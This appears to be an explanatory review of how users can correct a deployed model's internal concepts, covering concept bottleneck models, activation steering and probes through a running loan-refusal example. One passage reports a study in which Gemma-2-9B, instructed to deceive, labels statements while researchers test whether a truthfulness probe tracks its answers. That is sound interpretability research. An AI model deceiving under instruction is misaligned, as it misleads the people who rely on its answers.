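# Letting affected users correct a deployed AI model's internal concepts

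## What it means to correct a model's internal concepts

Many machine-learning models compute properties that people have names for before producing an answer. A model that scores loan applications may represent whether an applicant has a steady income, and a chatbot may represent whether the user is a teenager. Since about 2020, researchers have built models and tools that let a person change the model's value for such a property while the model is in use, and the model then recomputes its answer. The early work was meant for experts such as radiologists, but the same tools could also serve the people whose loans, diagnoses or conversations depend on the answer, or someone who acts for them.

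Suppose a freelance translator asks a bank for a loan. Clients pay her uneven amounts at irregular times, but her yearly income has barely changed in six years. From her account history, the bank's model computes that her income is unsteady and estimates a low chance of repayment, and the bank refuses the loan. All the bank's records about her are accurate, but the model's internal value for the steadiness of her income is wrong, and neither she nor the bank's staff would normally see that value.

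### Where someone can act

*Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (Freiesleben, Meding and König, 2026) describes a lender that approves an applicant when p(x) > τ. Here x is the information the lender holds about the applicant, p is the model that turns this information into a probability of repayment, and τ is the approval threshold. The value for "steady income" is inside p. Someone who wants a different result can act there or in four other places.

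| Place | What the person does | What stays as it was |
|---|---|---|
| Input data | Corrects a wrong record or adds a missing one | The way the model interprets records |
| Prompt (language models only) | Adds an instruction, such as to judge freelancers by their yearly total | The model itself, which may or may not follow the instruction |
| Internal concept | Sets "steady income" to the right value, so that the model recomputes its estimate | The records and the threshold |
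| Final output | Overrules the refusal | Everything the model computed |
| Retraining | Trains the model again on better examples | Her refusal, until the bank runs her application again |

When the data about a person are wrong, the data should be corrected. Freiesleben and colleagues mention duplicate entries in a credit history and public records that belong to someone else with the same name. The translator's data are right, so only a false edit to them would make her income look steadier. *Measuring What Matters* (2026), a paper on benchmarks for concept-based models, similarly distinguishes between a user correcting the concept that the model predicted and editing the raw input to switch that concept on or off.

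Sometimes the model never received the deciding evidence. Freiesleben and colleagues give the example of a student accused of cheating who brings her professor dated drafts and handwritten notes. If the translator has a two-year contract with a publisher and the bank's form has no field for contracts, an employee can still enter what the contract implies by setting "steady income". A concept control can therefore let people use evidence that the input form leaves out. It does not help in a dispute about τ, because τ reflects how much risk the bank has chosen to take.

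For a language model, a written instruction is the easiest correction to try, and it often works better than changing the model's internals. In *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?*, Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026) steered three small open models towards personality traits, sentiments and features of style, and scored the answers from 0 to 4 on a combined measure of concept, instruction-following and fluency. On one of the models, Gemma-2-9B, prompting averaged about 3.1 and the best internal method 2.56. Their scores were close on broad targets such as expressing autonomy, but when the target was a particular word or phrase, the best internal method fell to 1.72 while prompting stayed at around 3. The gap may be closing. In *Steer Like the LLM*, Heyman and Vandeputte (2026) trained an internal method to imitate the effect of a prompt, and it compared favourably with prompting on two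 of their three benchmarks.

Research on hiring found the opposite. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) tested four differently worded instructions telling language models not to discriminate between job candidates. The instructions worked in simple test cases. But when the researchers added a real company's name, a description of its culture or a demand for only the top 10% of candidates, interview rates differed by up to 12% between races or genders. Neutralising the models' internal representations of race and gender kept the difference below 2.5% throughout. Prompting therefore looks like a sensible first attempt at changing how a model writes, but a weak safeguard when a characteristic such as race must not affect its decisions.

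A concept correction differs from overruling a decision mainly in that a person supplies one intermediate value, in words that she and the bank both understand, and the model still makes the decision. Once the translator's "steady income" value is corrected, the model weighs her debts and savings as before, and it may still refuse her, though on better grounds. Overruling the refusal would get her the money without considering the rest of her file. It would also leave the wrong value in place, and if the bank uses that value to set her interest rate, she would pay for the mistake there.

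Correcting a concept changes the model's predicted value for that concept, not the concept in reality. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020), which introduced this kind of correction in its current form, stresses this distinction. Setting "steady income" to true does not change whether the person has one, so the correction's accuracy depends on the evidence for it.

### Reading a concept and changing it

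A *concept* here is a property people can name, such as "striped chest" or "steady income", that a model represents while computing its output. *Selective Concept Models* (Barker, Collins and colleagues, 2023) requires that people can both understand a concept and specify its value. People must be able to specify the value to correct it.

Nothing inside an ordinary neural network carries such a label. The network computes long lists of numbers, its *activations*, as it processes an input, and a concept is at best a pattern in them. To read the pattern, researchers train a probe, a small classifier that uses the activations to predict, for example, whether the user is a teenager. A probe that predicts well shows that the information is present, but not that the model uses it to produce the answer or that changing the pattern would change the answer. In 2020, Koh and colleagues wrote that even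 when a combination of neurons predicts a concept well, they saw no clear way to alter the activations so that only that concept changes.

There are now many more methods for altering activations, but the gap remains. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) took a probe that reads truthfulness from Gemma-2-9B and broke the model's activations into thousands of smaller features. They then removed features while the model, under instructions to deceive, labelled statements true or false. Removing features that the probe relied on heavily but that did not especially affect the model's answer flipped 6% of the answers. Removing the same number of features that mattered to both flipped 13% to 27%, depending on how many were removed, while removing random features flipped 1%. Even the effective removals did not make the model more truthful, because they pushed its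 answers towards "false" regardless of the statement. A change in outputs is therefore not enough to show that a builder has corrected the model.

*Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment* (Shafran and Geva, 2026) found the same weakness more widely, across 50 concepts and four families of language model. Probes often picked out directions in the activations that had little effect on the output, and a direction that promoted a concept in one context could suppress it in another.

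Some builders train separate tools to read a model's concepts and to change them. In *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024) worked with an open chatbot's user model, meaning what its activations encode about the person it is talking to. They trained reading probes to detect the user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status, and control probes to change how the model represents these attributes. For gender, the reading probes were right 94% of the time, but using them to change the activations altered the answers as intended on only 80% of test questions. The control probes were right 91% of the time and altered the answers as intended on 93% of questions.

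A developer can avoid much of this difficulty by using a concept bottleneck model (CBM), which first predicts a list of named concepts and then computes its output from that list alone. A person can replace a predicted value and have the model recompute its output, which is called a concept intervention. *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* (Bogani, Debole and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a photograph of a sparrow. The model misses the striped chest and names the wrong species. The user switches "striped chest" on, and the model names the right one. But the developer must choose the concepts before training and obtain examples labeled with them.

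The other family of controls works on models that weren't built this way, including most language models. Activation steering changes the activations during use, most simply by adding a vector that points towards the concept: h′ = h + αv, where h is the activations at some layer, v the steering vector and α the steering strength. It doesn't require a list of concepts fixed before training, but it does require access to the model's internals, and changing one concept can affect other parts of the model's output. When Chen and colleagues set a chatbot's internal representation of the user's socioeconomic status to low, it replied that there were no direct flights to Hawaii, although it had previously offered both direct and connecting flights.

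### Who makes the correction

An *affected user* is anyone whose interests depend on a model's output. The term covers two groups. An *assisted user* works or talks with the model, as a doctor or a bank's loan officer does. A *decision subject* is the person the output is about, such as the patient or the translator, who may never use the system. *Interpretable to Whom?* (Tomsett, Braines and colleagues, 2018) makes a similar distinction in its loan example, where the lender's employees operate the model and act on its results, while the applicant is affected by the decision.

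The translator knows how her income behaves, but she typically knows only the data she entered, not the value the model computed from it. *Designing for Contestation* (2021), which uses the example of a group of Houston teachers who lost their contracts, describes decision subjects as having little information about how an algorithmic decision was made or how to contest it. The loan officer may have the model's output on screen, but knows only what is in the file about the translator's income.

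The officer and the translator also have different incentives. An officer has some reason to want the concept right, because the bank loses money on bad loans and business on wrongful refusals. The bank here is the *deployer*, the organisation that puts the model to use. The translator gains from the value "steady" whether or not it is true. Tomsett and colleagues note that a lender may worry about applicants gaming a model they understand too well. That worry is reasonable and affects what evidence a bank should ask for, but it does not make the translator wrong about her own income.

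Research has concentrated on the users a model assists, rather than the people its decisions affect. Koh and colleagues simulated a radiologist's corrections by looking up the true value of each concept. Bogani and colleagues had 705 participants classify emails or birds, and the results did not affect the participants' own lives. In *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* (2025), participants accepted or rejected other people's loan requests. *Understanding Decision Subjects' Engagement with and Perceived Fairness of AI Models* (2024) did put participants in the position of small business owners applying to a lending model. They could improve their qualifications or stop applying, but they could not correct the model.

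Chatbots are a partial exception because the user is also the person the concept describes. Chen and colleagues let 19 people see and change what a chatbot's activations encoded about them. None of them needed a bank's permission or had a loan at stake, so the results apply only partly to the translator.

### Three purposes that need different tests

Users can change the same setting for different reasons. A user of Chen and colleagues' dashboard may set her education to "college" because the chatbot has it wrong, or because she likes technical answers, whatever her schooling. If she would rather her education not affect the answers at all, setting it to any level would not achieve that.

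**Correcting a factual error** means changing a value that has a right answer outside the model. For example, the translator's income either meets the bank's definition of steady or does not. The correction succeeds if the new value fits the evidence and the model's outputs are then right more often. When Koh and colleagues replaced just two predicted concepts with true ones, the typical error in grading knee arthritis fell from over 0.4 to about 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 3. People supply correct values less reliably than a lookup does. In *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration* (2025), interventions by experts lowered the model's accuracy, as did those by laypeople working with an accurate model. Participants seemed to be trying out values to see what would happen, so the number of logged edits is a poor measure of how many corrections people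 made.

Some concepts should be excluded from a decision even when the model's value for them is correct, as with an applicant's race. Overwriting the value would only move the applicant from one group to another. Karvonen and Marks instead shifted the activations to the midpoint between the two groups, while the selective concept models (SCOMs) of Barker and colleagues can drop a concept from the prediction without retraining. This kind of correction should be judged by whether the output stays the same when only the excluded property differs, not by accuracy. The output should also stay the same when the model could infer the property from other information. Karvonen and Marks checked this by removing names from résumés and adding membership of an alumni network at a historically Black or a predominantly White college.

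Equal outputs may still be too weak a standard. In *Fair outputs, Biased Internals*, Tripathy and Buckmann (2026) gave language models 1,500 pairs of mortgage applications that differed only in names associated with Black or White applicants, and found no bias in the decisions. Yet the models' activations separated the two groups, and when they amplified that difference at sensitive layers, nearly all the targeted decisions reversed. They multiplied the difference by as much as 40, so this result doesn't show how the models would treat everyday applications. But they also had a second language model rewrite the prompt until bias appeared, a method that needs no access to the internals.

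Some corrections set a preference that no fact can settle, such as how technical a chatbot's explanation should be or how many features a birdwatcher wants to consider. Barker and colleagues collected 900 selections of concepts for bird photographs and found that people varied in how many they chose and tended to favour less informative ones. Those choices would look poor if judged as corrections of fact, but as preferences they succeed if the person gets what she asked for and the answer stays good in other respects. Xu and colleagues' combined score roughly measures this.

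The translator's complaint is about a fact. If the bank treated it as a preference, any applicant could declare her own income steady. Treating it as an exclusion would stop the model from considering steady income at all, even though it should count in the translator's favour.

Anyone who builds a control of this kind has a series of choices to make, roughly in this order:

1. Whether to train a classifier that computes its output from named concepts.
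2. Which concepts people will see, and which of those they can correct or remove.
3. For a language model without such a list, how to change a concept in the activations, and how strongly.
4. How to present the control so that people use it and correct the right things.
5. How to test that a correction changes the model's behaviour as intended.
6. Whether a correction ends with the case or carries over to later ones.
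7. Who may change which concept, and on what evidence.
8. How to keep people from using the control to get results they have no claim to.

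## Building a classifier whose concepts can be overwritten

A concept bottleneck model has a separate part for each of its two steps. The concept predictor g computes the concept values ĉ from the input x, such as an applicant's account history, and the label predictor f computes the output ŷ from those values alone:

ĉ = g(x) and ŷ = f(ĉ)

Usually g is a large neural network and f is small, often just a weighted sum. If the concepts are yes-or-no properties, each value in ĉ is the estimated probability, between 0 and 1, that the corresponding concept applies.

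In a concept intervention, the person replaces ĉⱼ with their own value cⱼ for concept j. The system keeps the other values and reruns only f.

The correction works because the concepts are f's only input. Koh and colleagues contrast this with two designs that could look the same on a loan officer's screen. In one, a network predicts the concepts and the output separately from the same input, so editing a concept doesn't change the output. In the other, the final stage receives both the concepts and the raw input, so a correction has some effect, but the model may still infer the old value from the input. A bank that buys a scoring model with a panel of "key factors" should therefore check whether the score depends on those factors alone.

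### The translator's loan in numbers

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose the bank's model has three concepts and f is a weighted sum:

score = 2.0 × steady income − 1.5 × high debt + 1.0 × long credit history − 1.2

The model uses the logistic function 1 / (1 + e⁻ˢ) to turn the score s into an approval probability, which here is its estimate of the chance that the applicant will repay. A score of 0 gives 50%. g computes 0.2 for steady income, 0.3 for high debt and 0.8 for long credit history from the translator's account history. A loan officer then sets steady income to 1.

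| | Predicted value | Weight | Contribution before | Contribution after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady income | 0.2, corrected to 1 | 2.0 | 0.40 | 2.00 |
| High debt | 0.3 | −1.5 | −0.45 | −0.45 |
| Long credit history | 0.8 | 1.0 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Bias (a fixed starting amount) | | | −1.20 | −1.20 |
| Score | | | −0.45 | 1.15 |
| Approval probability | | | 39% | 76% |

The correction adds 2.0 × (1 − 0.2) = 1.6 to the score, whatever the other values are. Because f is so simple, the bank can work out in advance what every possible correction would do and show the applicant the calculation. An officer who finds the evidence good but not conclusive could enter 0.8 instead of 1, which gives 68%.

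The example also shows that correcting a concept doesn't change the bank's approval threshold or the weights in f. If the bank approves only above 80%, the translator is still refused. If f gave steady income a weight of 0.1, even a perfectly accurate correction would hardly matter. Someone who thinks the weight itself is wrong can't fix it by overwriting a concept.

### The knee and bird experiments

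Researchers built models with this structure at least as early as 2009, but ordinary neural networks soon overtook them in accuracy. Koh and colleagues revived the design in 2020 by taking a standard image network, resizing one layer to have one unit per concept, and penalising the network during training when those units didn't match the concept labels.

The researchers tested the bottleneck models on two tasks. The first used 36,369 observations of knees from 4,172 patients, with ten concepts such as bone spurs and narrowing of the joint space, to predict an arthritis grade from 0 to 3. The second used 11,788 photographs of birds, with 112 concepts such as wing colour and beak shape, to identify which of 200 species each bird belonged to. On the knee task, the bottleneck models had a typical error of 0.42 to 0.44, no worse than the 0.44 of a standard network. On the bird task, they named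 the wrong species in 20% to 24% of photographs, compared with 17.5% for the standard network.

For the knees, the researchers used separate data to rank the concepts by how much correcting each one helped, then replaced their values in that order. The first two replacements reduced the error to about 0.3. For the birds, they replaced related concepts together, such as all the wing colours, and took the groups in random order. The gains were also large, but appeared only after they had replaced several groups.

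All these corrections came from the datasets' ground-truth labels, not from people working with the model. For the knees, these labels were mostly one radiologist's readings. For the birds, crowdworkers had described the photographs inconsistently, so the researchers took a majority vote within each species. If most crows in the data had black wings, every crow was labeled as having black wings. A correction therefore gave the model the typical value for the right species, which is a strong hint at the answer. Koh and colleagues call the bird results optimistic.

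The most useful finding for a builder may be that accuracy doesn't predict how a model responds to correction. Someone comparing two models on accuracy alone could easily pick the one that people can't correct. When the researchers replaced a three-layer f in the knee model with a single weighted sum, the errors on grades and concepts stayed about the same, but corrections helped less. They couldn't explain why. One knee model, trained to prioritize the grade far above the concepts, got slightly worse when they gave it true concept values.

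### How training decides what a correction does

Koh and colleagues compared three ways of training g and f, which differ in what f learns from.

In *independent* training, g learns to predict concepts from inputs, and f separately learns to predict outcomes from the true concept values. When a person later enters a true value, f receives the same kind of input it was trained on. Without corrections, f is at a disadvantage because it has to use g's uncertain predictions, which it was not trained on. On the knee task, the independent model had a slightly higher error than the others before any correction (0.435 against 0.418) and the lowest error once all ten concepts were correct.

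In *sequential* training, developers train g first and then train f on g's predictions. This lets f adapt to the values g tends to produce, which helps until someone enters a value that g would never produce. Suppose, to continue the invented example, that g gives 0.6 to applicants whose income is steady and 0.2 to those whose income is not. To get the same difference of 2.0 in the score from this narrower range, f must learn a weight of 5 instead of 2. An officer who now enters 1 raises the score by 4, and the translator's approval probability goes to 96%. To get the sensible 76%, the officer would have to enter 0.6, which no officer would think of doing.

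*Joint* training adjusts g and f together to minimise a single sum:

error on the outcome + λ × error on the concepts

The developer chooses λ. A large λ keeps the concept values close to their labels, but with a small one the network can turn "steady income" into whatever number best predicts repayment, even if the name on the screen no longer describes that number. The knee model that got worse when its concepts were corrected was a joint model with λ = 0.01.

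In Koh and colleagues' sequential and joint bird models, f received raw scores with no upper limit instead of probabilities, so there was no obvious number to enter for "true". The researchers used the 95th percentile of the scores seen in training for true and the 5th for false. When they rebuilt the joint model to pass probabilities to f, corrections worked better, but the error before correction rose from 19.9% to 22.4%.

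Later work mostly supports independent training for models that people will correct. *A Closer Look at the Intervention Procedure of Concept Bottleneck Models* (2023) found that independently trained models generally respond best to corrections. On SkinCon, a dataset of skin images, giving sequential and joint models the true concept values increased their error, whichever concepts the researchers chose to correct. But independent training can make a model less accurate. In *Learning to Receive Help* (2023), Espinosa Zarlenga, Weller and colleagues trained their own bird classifiers and got 60% accuracy from the independent version, compared with 75% to 78% from the joint ones. That gap is much wider than the one Koh and colleagues had found.

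*What's in the Bottle?* (Knab, Steinmann and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 100 papers on these models, found no dominant way to train them.

### What the concept list costs

Most organisations don't have the concept labels that all three methods need. A bank knows which past borrowers repaid, but probably never recorded which of them had a steady income. Even a short list of concepts requires many labels. Bogani and colleagues used two six-concept models in their user studies. They trained f on the outcomes of 551 emails and 51 birds, but training g took 6,384 concept values for the emails and 28,470 for the birds.

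Concept labels can pay for part of themselves. On the knees, Koh and colleagues' sequential model needed only about a quarter of the data to match the standard network. They also analysed a simple case in which the concepts depend linearly on the input, and the outcome on the concepts, apart from random noise. With plenty of training data, the excess error of an independent bottleneck, as a fraction of a standard model's, is at most

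(k/d × σ²_Y + σ²_C) / (σ²_Y + σ²_C)

where k is the number of concepts, d the number of measurements in the input, and σ²_C and σ²_Y the variance of the noise in the concepts and in the outcome. With 10 concepts, 200 measurements and an outcome four times as noisy as the concepts, the fraction is 0.24. Loan repayment is a noisy outcome, since people fall ill or lose clients, so a bank might benefit from a short list with clean labels.

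That calculation assumes that the concepts capture everything in the input that matters to the outcome. Developers rarely know whether they do, and missing concepts can make the model much less accurate. When Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues kept only a quarter of the bird concept groups, the independent model's accuracy fell from 60% to 45%, and that of one joint model from 75% to 60%. Missing concepts can also distort the remaining ones during joint training. If the bank's list has no entry for savings, joint training can reduce the network's error by letting savings influence "long credit history". Researchers call this leakage, which means that concept values pass information about the input to the output that isn't part of what the concepts are supposed to mean.

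A single number per concept is also ambiguous. Knab and colleagues point out that a value near 0 can mean that the evidence is weak, that the concept is definitely absent, or that nobody knows. For a customer who opened her account last month, "steady income: 0" might mean any of these. A bank would do better to record "unknown" separately, so that an officer can see whether a correction fills a gap or contradicts a finding.

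### Concepts with more room, and practice at being corrected

A developer who finds the list of concepts too narrow may add units to the bottleneck that aren't tied to any concept. This restores accuracy, but correcting the concepts then no longer gives users control over the model's predictions. *Concept Embedding Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, Barbiero and colleagues, 2022) reports tests of such hybrids in which correcting the concepts had little effect on accuracy.

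Their own answer was to give each concept more room. A concept embedding model computes two lists of numbers, or vectors, for every concept: e⁺ for the case where it is present and e⁻ for the case where it is absent. It also estimates a probability p that the concept is present, and passes f a mixture:

e = p × e⁺ + (1 − p) × e⁻

If the model estimates p = 0.1 but an expert knows that the concept is present, she sets p to 1. This changes the input to f from 0.1e⁺ + 0.9e⁻ to e⁺ alone. To prepare f for such corrections, the researchers replaced each concept's p with its true value with 25% probability during training.

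The embedding model works much better than models with one number per concept when the list of concepts is short. In the 2023 comparison on birds, cutting the concept groups to a quarter lowered its accuracy only from 79% to just under 76%. It also tolerated a few wrong corrections better. Espinosa Zarlenga, Barbiero and colleagues suggest that even the "wrong" vector carries useful information about the image.

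Both vectors, however, come from the applicant's own data and can contain much more than whether her income is steady. Two applicants with identical values for every concept may therefore get different results, and the bank can no longer present the decision as a sum of three contributions. That may be acceptable for a radiologist, who can check the X-ray herself and reject the grade, but the list of concepts loses most of its usefulness for an applicant who has nothing else to go on.

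*Learning to Receive Help* extends the training idea to whole sequences of simulated corrections. The penalty for a wrong answer grows by a factor of 1.1 with every correction, so a mistake after five corrections is penalised about 1.6 times as heavily as one made before any. The model also learns during this training to choose which concept a person should check next. For a loan officer with time to check only two of thirty values, this guidance could be more useful than the gain in accuracy.

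Correcting about a quarter of the concepts, picked at random, raised accuracy by around 10% on birds and on celebrity faces. Before any correction, the models did about as well as ordinary embedding models. But Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues detected more leakage in these models than in the earlier designs. They also warn that the training makes a model more responsive to any correction, including a malicious one. All the simulated corrections were true, so the model learned to rely on corrections no matter who makes them. A bank can't assume its applicants' corrections will be true when they gain from one particular answer.

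### Doing without concept labels

Much recent work tries to avoid hand labelling altogether. Knab and colleagues describe a shift towards using a language model to propose concepts and a vision-language model, which matches images with text, to detect them. A developer can now get a list of several hundred concepts for a task without asking an expert or labelling a picture.

Some of these methods start from a network that already works. In *Post-hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, Yuksekgonul, Wang and Zou (2022) keep the network frozen and look for each concept in its activations. For "stripes", they collect 50 pairs of images with and without stripes and fit a boundary between the two groups' activations. The concept's vector is the direction perpendicular to that boundary, and a new image's concept value is how far its activations extend in that direction. They then train a simple f on those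 values. The example images can come from a different dataset. If there are none, a model trained on images and text together can produce the vector from the word "stripes".

The loss of accuracy depends on how well the concepts suit the task. In telling malignant from benign skin lesions, a classifier using eight concepts scored 0.947, compared with 0.963 for the original network, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes of everyday objects, accuracy fell from 70% to 52%. Concepts derived from words raised it to 60%, but Yuksekgonul and colleagues caution that the image-and-text model is less reliable on specialist terms such as "blue-whitish veil", a sign of melanoma.

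To recover the rest, they add a second path that runs from the network's activations straight to the output and corrects errors in the predictions made from the concepts. This brought accuracy on CIFAR-100 to 68%. If the translator corrected "steady income", that would still add 1.6 to her score, but the second path would still use the same irregular payments from her account history and could still lower her score because of them.

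A more basic problem is that concepts nobody has labelled by hand may not match their names. In *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, Schmalwasser, Blunk and colleagues (2026) built bottlenecks from random directions, which did about as well on CIFAR-100 as bottlenecks of the same size with real concept names. A trained f can often reconstruct the information needed for its predictions from meaningless values, so high accuracy is no evidence that the values mean anything.

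To expose this, they used artificial images of single objects, such as a red striped square, for which the correct rule from concepts to classes is known. Each model was close to 100% accurate with the f it had learned. When they replaced f with the correct rule, accuracy fell to 21% for a model that had learned its concepts from images of a very different kind, and to 4% for one that had learned them from an object detector's labels. Random guessing would score 3%. The detector was built for natural photographs and handled plain shapes on white backgrounds badly, so the drop won't be the same size on every task. The experiment also didn't test corrections. But if f has learned to treat the "striped" value as a code for something else, a person who sets that value correctly gives f misleading information.

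Schmalwasser and colleagues also found that consistent labelling errors do more harm than random ones. When they flipped 25% of the true concept labels at random, the model still scored 98% under the correct rule, because random errors cancel out in training. Consistent errors, such as a labelling model marking a boat wherever it detects water, do not cancel out. A bank could therefore tolerate some careless labelling by its staff. A language model that marked every freelancer's income as unsteady would be a much bigger problem, because g would learn the same mistake the control is meant to correct.

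A related weakness arises when one weighted sum produces the concept values and another turns them into the output. Together, the two are equivalent to a single weighted sum of the network's activations, so the concept values in between need not mean anything. *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models* reports that this "linearity problem" lets recent models bypass their concepts entirely, and proposes adding a non-linear layer after the concept values to fix it. It also lists the accuracy gap with ordinary networks as one of the remaining problems.

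Even the tests of correction in this newer work depend on labels. *Caption Bottleneck Models* (2026) replaces the list of values with a written caption that a person can edit. Adding one phrase to the caption raised accuracy by 12 to 14 percentage points on the most frequently misclassified classes. But the phrase was always the top-ranked concept of the correct class, so whoever added it had to know the correct class already.

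### Choosing a design

The choice depends mainly on who will make the corrections, how much a wrong output harms them, and how many concept labels the deployer can afford.

For a decision like the translator's, the original design still looks best: a short list of concepts, labels from people, independent training and no second path around the concepts. She can't inspect the rest of the model, so the decision should depend only on the values she sees. If accuracy is too low, the bank should look for the missing concept before adding embeddings or a second path. Given the knee results, it should also try both a weighted sum and a slightly larger f, and compare them on past applications after replacing the predicted values with the labelled ones. The bank will find few models to copy. More than 80% of the papers in Knab and colleagues' survey work only with images. Only seven of the works they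 list use tables of data like a bank's, and five of those also use images.

Concept embeddings are easier to justify when the person making corrections is an expert who can check the output herself, as a radiologist can, especially if the list of concepts is bound to be incomplete. Training with simulated corrections also makes sense in this case, provided the expert is usually right and has nothing to gain from a particular answer.

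If a developer has no concept labels, a post-hoc model or machine-made labels will do for low-stakes uses such as sorting a photo collection. For higher-stakes uses, people should label at least a few hundred cases from the actual task so that the developer can check each concept against them. To test concepts learned from borrowed examples, Schmalwasser and colleagues train a small classifier to tell those examples from the task's own data. The better it separates the two, the less the concepts can be trusted. In their tests, the classifier's success correlated above 0.9 with the errors in the concept values. This check needs no concept labels from the task, so a developer can run it before deciding whether to pay for any.

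## Choosing which concepts people see, correct or remove

The bank's model in the examples so far has only three concepts, so an officer can check them all. Most real lists are longer. The 112 bird concepts, for example, form 28 groups when related concepts are combined. An officer who faces thirty values will probably check the first few and trust the rest. People can weigh only a few things at once, so Barker and colleagues designed selective concept models (SCOMs) to work with a handful of concepts at a time.

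### Predicting from any subset

If a developer shortens the list of concepts before training, everyone gets the same short list. With a SCOM, people can choose the concepts for each case, and the model predicts from those alone without retraining. The design keeps the concept predictor g and changes only the label predictor f, which must handle missing values.

Setting a concept to 0, the simplest way to leave it out, marks it as certainly absent. Suppose an officer wants an estimate for the translator that ignores debt. If the bank sets "high debt" to 0, f calculates the translator's approval probability as if she certainly did not have high debt, and it rises from 39% to 50%. The probability would rise much more for an applicant who did have high debt.

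A SCOM avoids this with a mask, a list that has a 1 for every concept in use and a 0 for every other. It multiplies each concept value by its mask entry and then attaches the mask itself:

concept values (steady income, high debt, long credit history): (0.2, 0.3, 0.8)

mask: (1, 0, 1)

input to f: (0.2, 0, 0.8, 1, 0, 1)

The fifth number distinguishes "debt not used" from "no debt", so f can learn a default for the missing value. For example, if past applicants averaged 0.4 on high debt, a reasonable f would subtract 1.5 × 0.4 = 0.6 from the score and output 35% for the translator.

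To train f, Barker and colleagues draw a new random mask for every batch of examples. They pick how many concepts to keep, with every number equally likely, then pick that many at random. Because f must handle so many combinations, it needs more capacity than a weighted sum, and theirs had two hidden layers of 100 units. A bank using such a network could no longer show applicants a simple calculation. With three concepts, it could instead publish a separate weighted sum for each of the seven non-empty subsets, but 28 concepts would require more than 268 million sums.

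The model can also suggest a subset. Barker and colleagues look for the concepts that share the most information with the output. In practice, they pick the set that leaves f least uncertain, which they measure by the entropy of its output:

H = −Σ p(y) log p(y)

Here p(y) is the probability that f gives to output y when it uses only that set. H is 0 when f gives one output a probability of 1, and highest when all outputs are equally likely. The two criteria agree only if f is well trained, since a badly trained f can give a wrong output a high probability.

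Testing every set of six concepts out of 28 would take 376,740 predictions for each photograph, so the search is greedy. *Forward selection* starts with no concepts and repeatedly adds the one that lowers the entropy most. *Backward elimination* starts with all of them and repeatedly removes the one whose removal affects f least. Backward elimination takes 385 predictions to go from 28 concepts to six.

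The table gives the percentage of birds that the model named correctly with each method. The last column uses sets that people chose.

| Concepts used | Backward | Forward | Random | Chosen by people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22.4 | 16.1 | 4.4 | 0.0 |
| 3 | 71.1 | 46.4 | 26.9 | 18.9 |
| 6 | 75.5 | 62.6 | 55.5 | 42.7 |
| 12 | 75.8 | 65.7 | 71.3 | 53.0 |
| All 28 | 75.3 | 75.3 | 75.3 | – |

In their text, Barker and colleagues report 76.1% accuracy for backward elimination with six concepts, slightly more than in their table. By either figure, dropping 22 of the 28 concepts did not reduce accuracy. Forward selection did much worse, and with 12 concepts it was less accurate than random choice, probably because it scores the first concepts individually and so misses those that are informative only in combination.

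Each correction also improves accuracy more in a small set. In experiments, replacing randomly chosen values with true ones raised accuracy faster for small sets than for the full list, and after a few corrections the small sets gave higher accuracy.

This method favours concepts that make the model confident, which is a problem when it is used to decide what an officer sees. If the model's estimate of the translator's income is uncertain, that value does little to make the model confident in its output, and the method may drop it from the screen even though it is the value most worth checking. A bank should keep the full list available to the officer.

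### When people choose for themselves

The figures for people come from an experiment in which Barker and colleagues recruited 30 US participants online. Each participant looked at 30 photographs of birds and ticked every concept that seemed relevant to naming the species. The researchers released the 900 selections as a dataset called CUB-Sel. When several people looked at the same photograph, their selections differed by 9.6 concepts on average, about a third of the list, so one fixed set of concepts would not suit them all.

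But the model performed worse with their choices than with random ones, at every size. People often ticked "shape" and "bill length", which backward elimination rarely selected. They seldom ticked "nape colour" or "under-tail colour", and some said they struggled to understand such concepts.

The experiment measured how useful the concepts were to the model, but a person naming the bird might need different ones. The participants weren't bird experts, and none of them corrected a value. Barker and colleagues left it to future work to test the full cycle, in which people receive a suggested list, adapt it and then make corrections. The evidence that short lists help people make corrections therefore comes from simulations.

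For now, it seems best to let the software propose a list of concepts and let people add to it. Removing concepts needs more caution, because an officer who removes an unfamiliar but informative concept can make the estimate worse without noticing.

### Newer ways to shorten the list

Later designs mostly put the concepts in a fixed order and let people or the model decide how far down to go. Chen, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Matryoshka Concept Bottleneck Models*, rank the concepts once, before training. The next concept on the list is always the one with the highest value of

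information about the output − average overlap with the concepts already listed

Once "red breast" is on the list, for example, "red chest" adds almost nothing, so "beak shape" comes next. The model has a separate weighted sum for each of several list lengths, so a bank using a shorter list would still have a calculation it could show. On a bird dataset, the model was 63% accurate with the first 16 of the 112 concepts, 72% with the first 32 and 73% with all of them. On another dataset, with 256 concepts, it needed about half the list to come close to the accuracy it had with the full list.

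One of their results matters for builders who expect only some concepts to be corrected. After they corrected the first 16 values, the weighted sum for 16 concepts was right 89% of the time. The sum for all 112, which mixed those true values with uncorrected predictions, was right 83% of the time.

Chen, Lin and colleagues also argue that the number of concepts a person must check grows only with the logarithm of the list's length. By their theorem, if each list is twice as long as the one before, the chance of needing the next list must halve each time for this to hold. On birds, they fitted a rate of decline of about 4%, so the reduction in checking there should be much smaller than logarithmic growth would give.

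In *AnyBottle*, Stammer, Rao and colleagues (2026) build a short list of concepts without any concept labels. They start with an accurate but opaque model, the "teacher", and thousands of unnamed patterns found in a network's activations. In each round, they add to a small model the pattern that best explains where it still disagrees with the teacher. The finished model uses the patterns in order and stops once it is confident enough. It needed two patterns to pass 90% confidence on a photograph of a gorilla and three on one of a boxer dog. A difficult photograph of a polar bear took 14 patterns to reach 95%.

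The method copies the teacher's mistakes as well as its accuracy, as Stammer and colleagues acknowledge. Stopping once confidence is high is also risky for people like the translator. If two concepts are enough for a confident refusal, the officer may never see the concept value that would have changed the decision.

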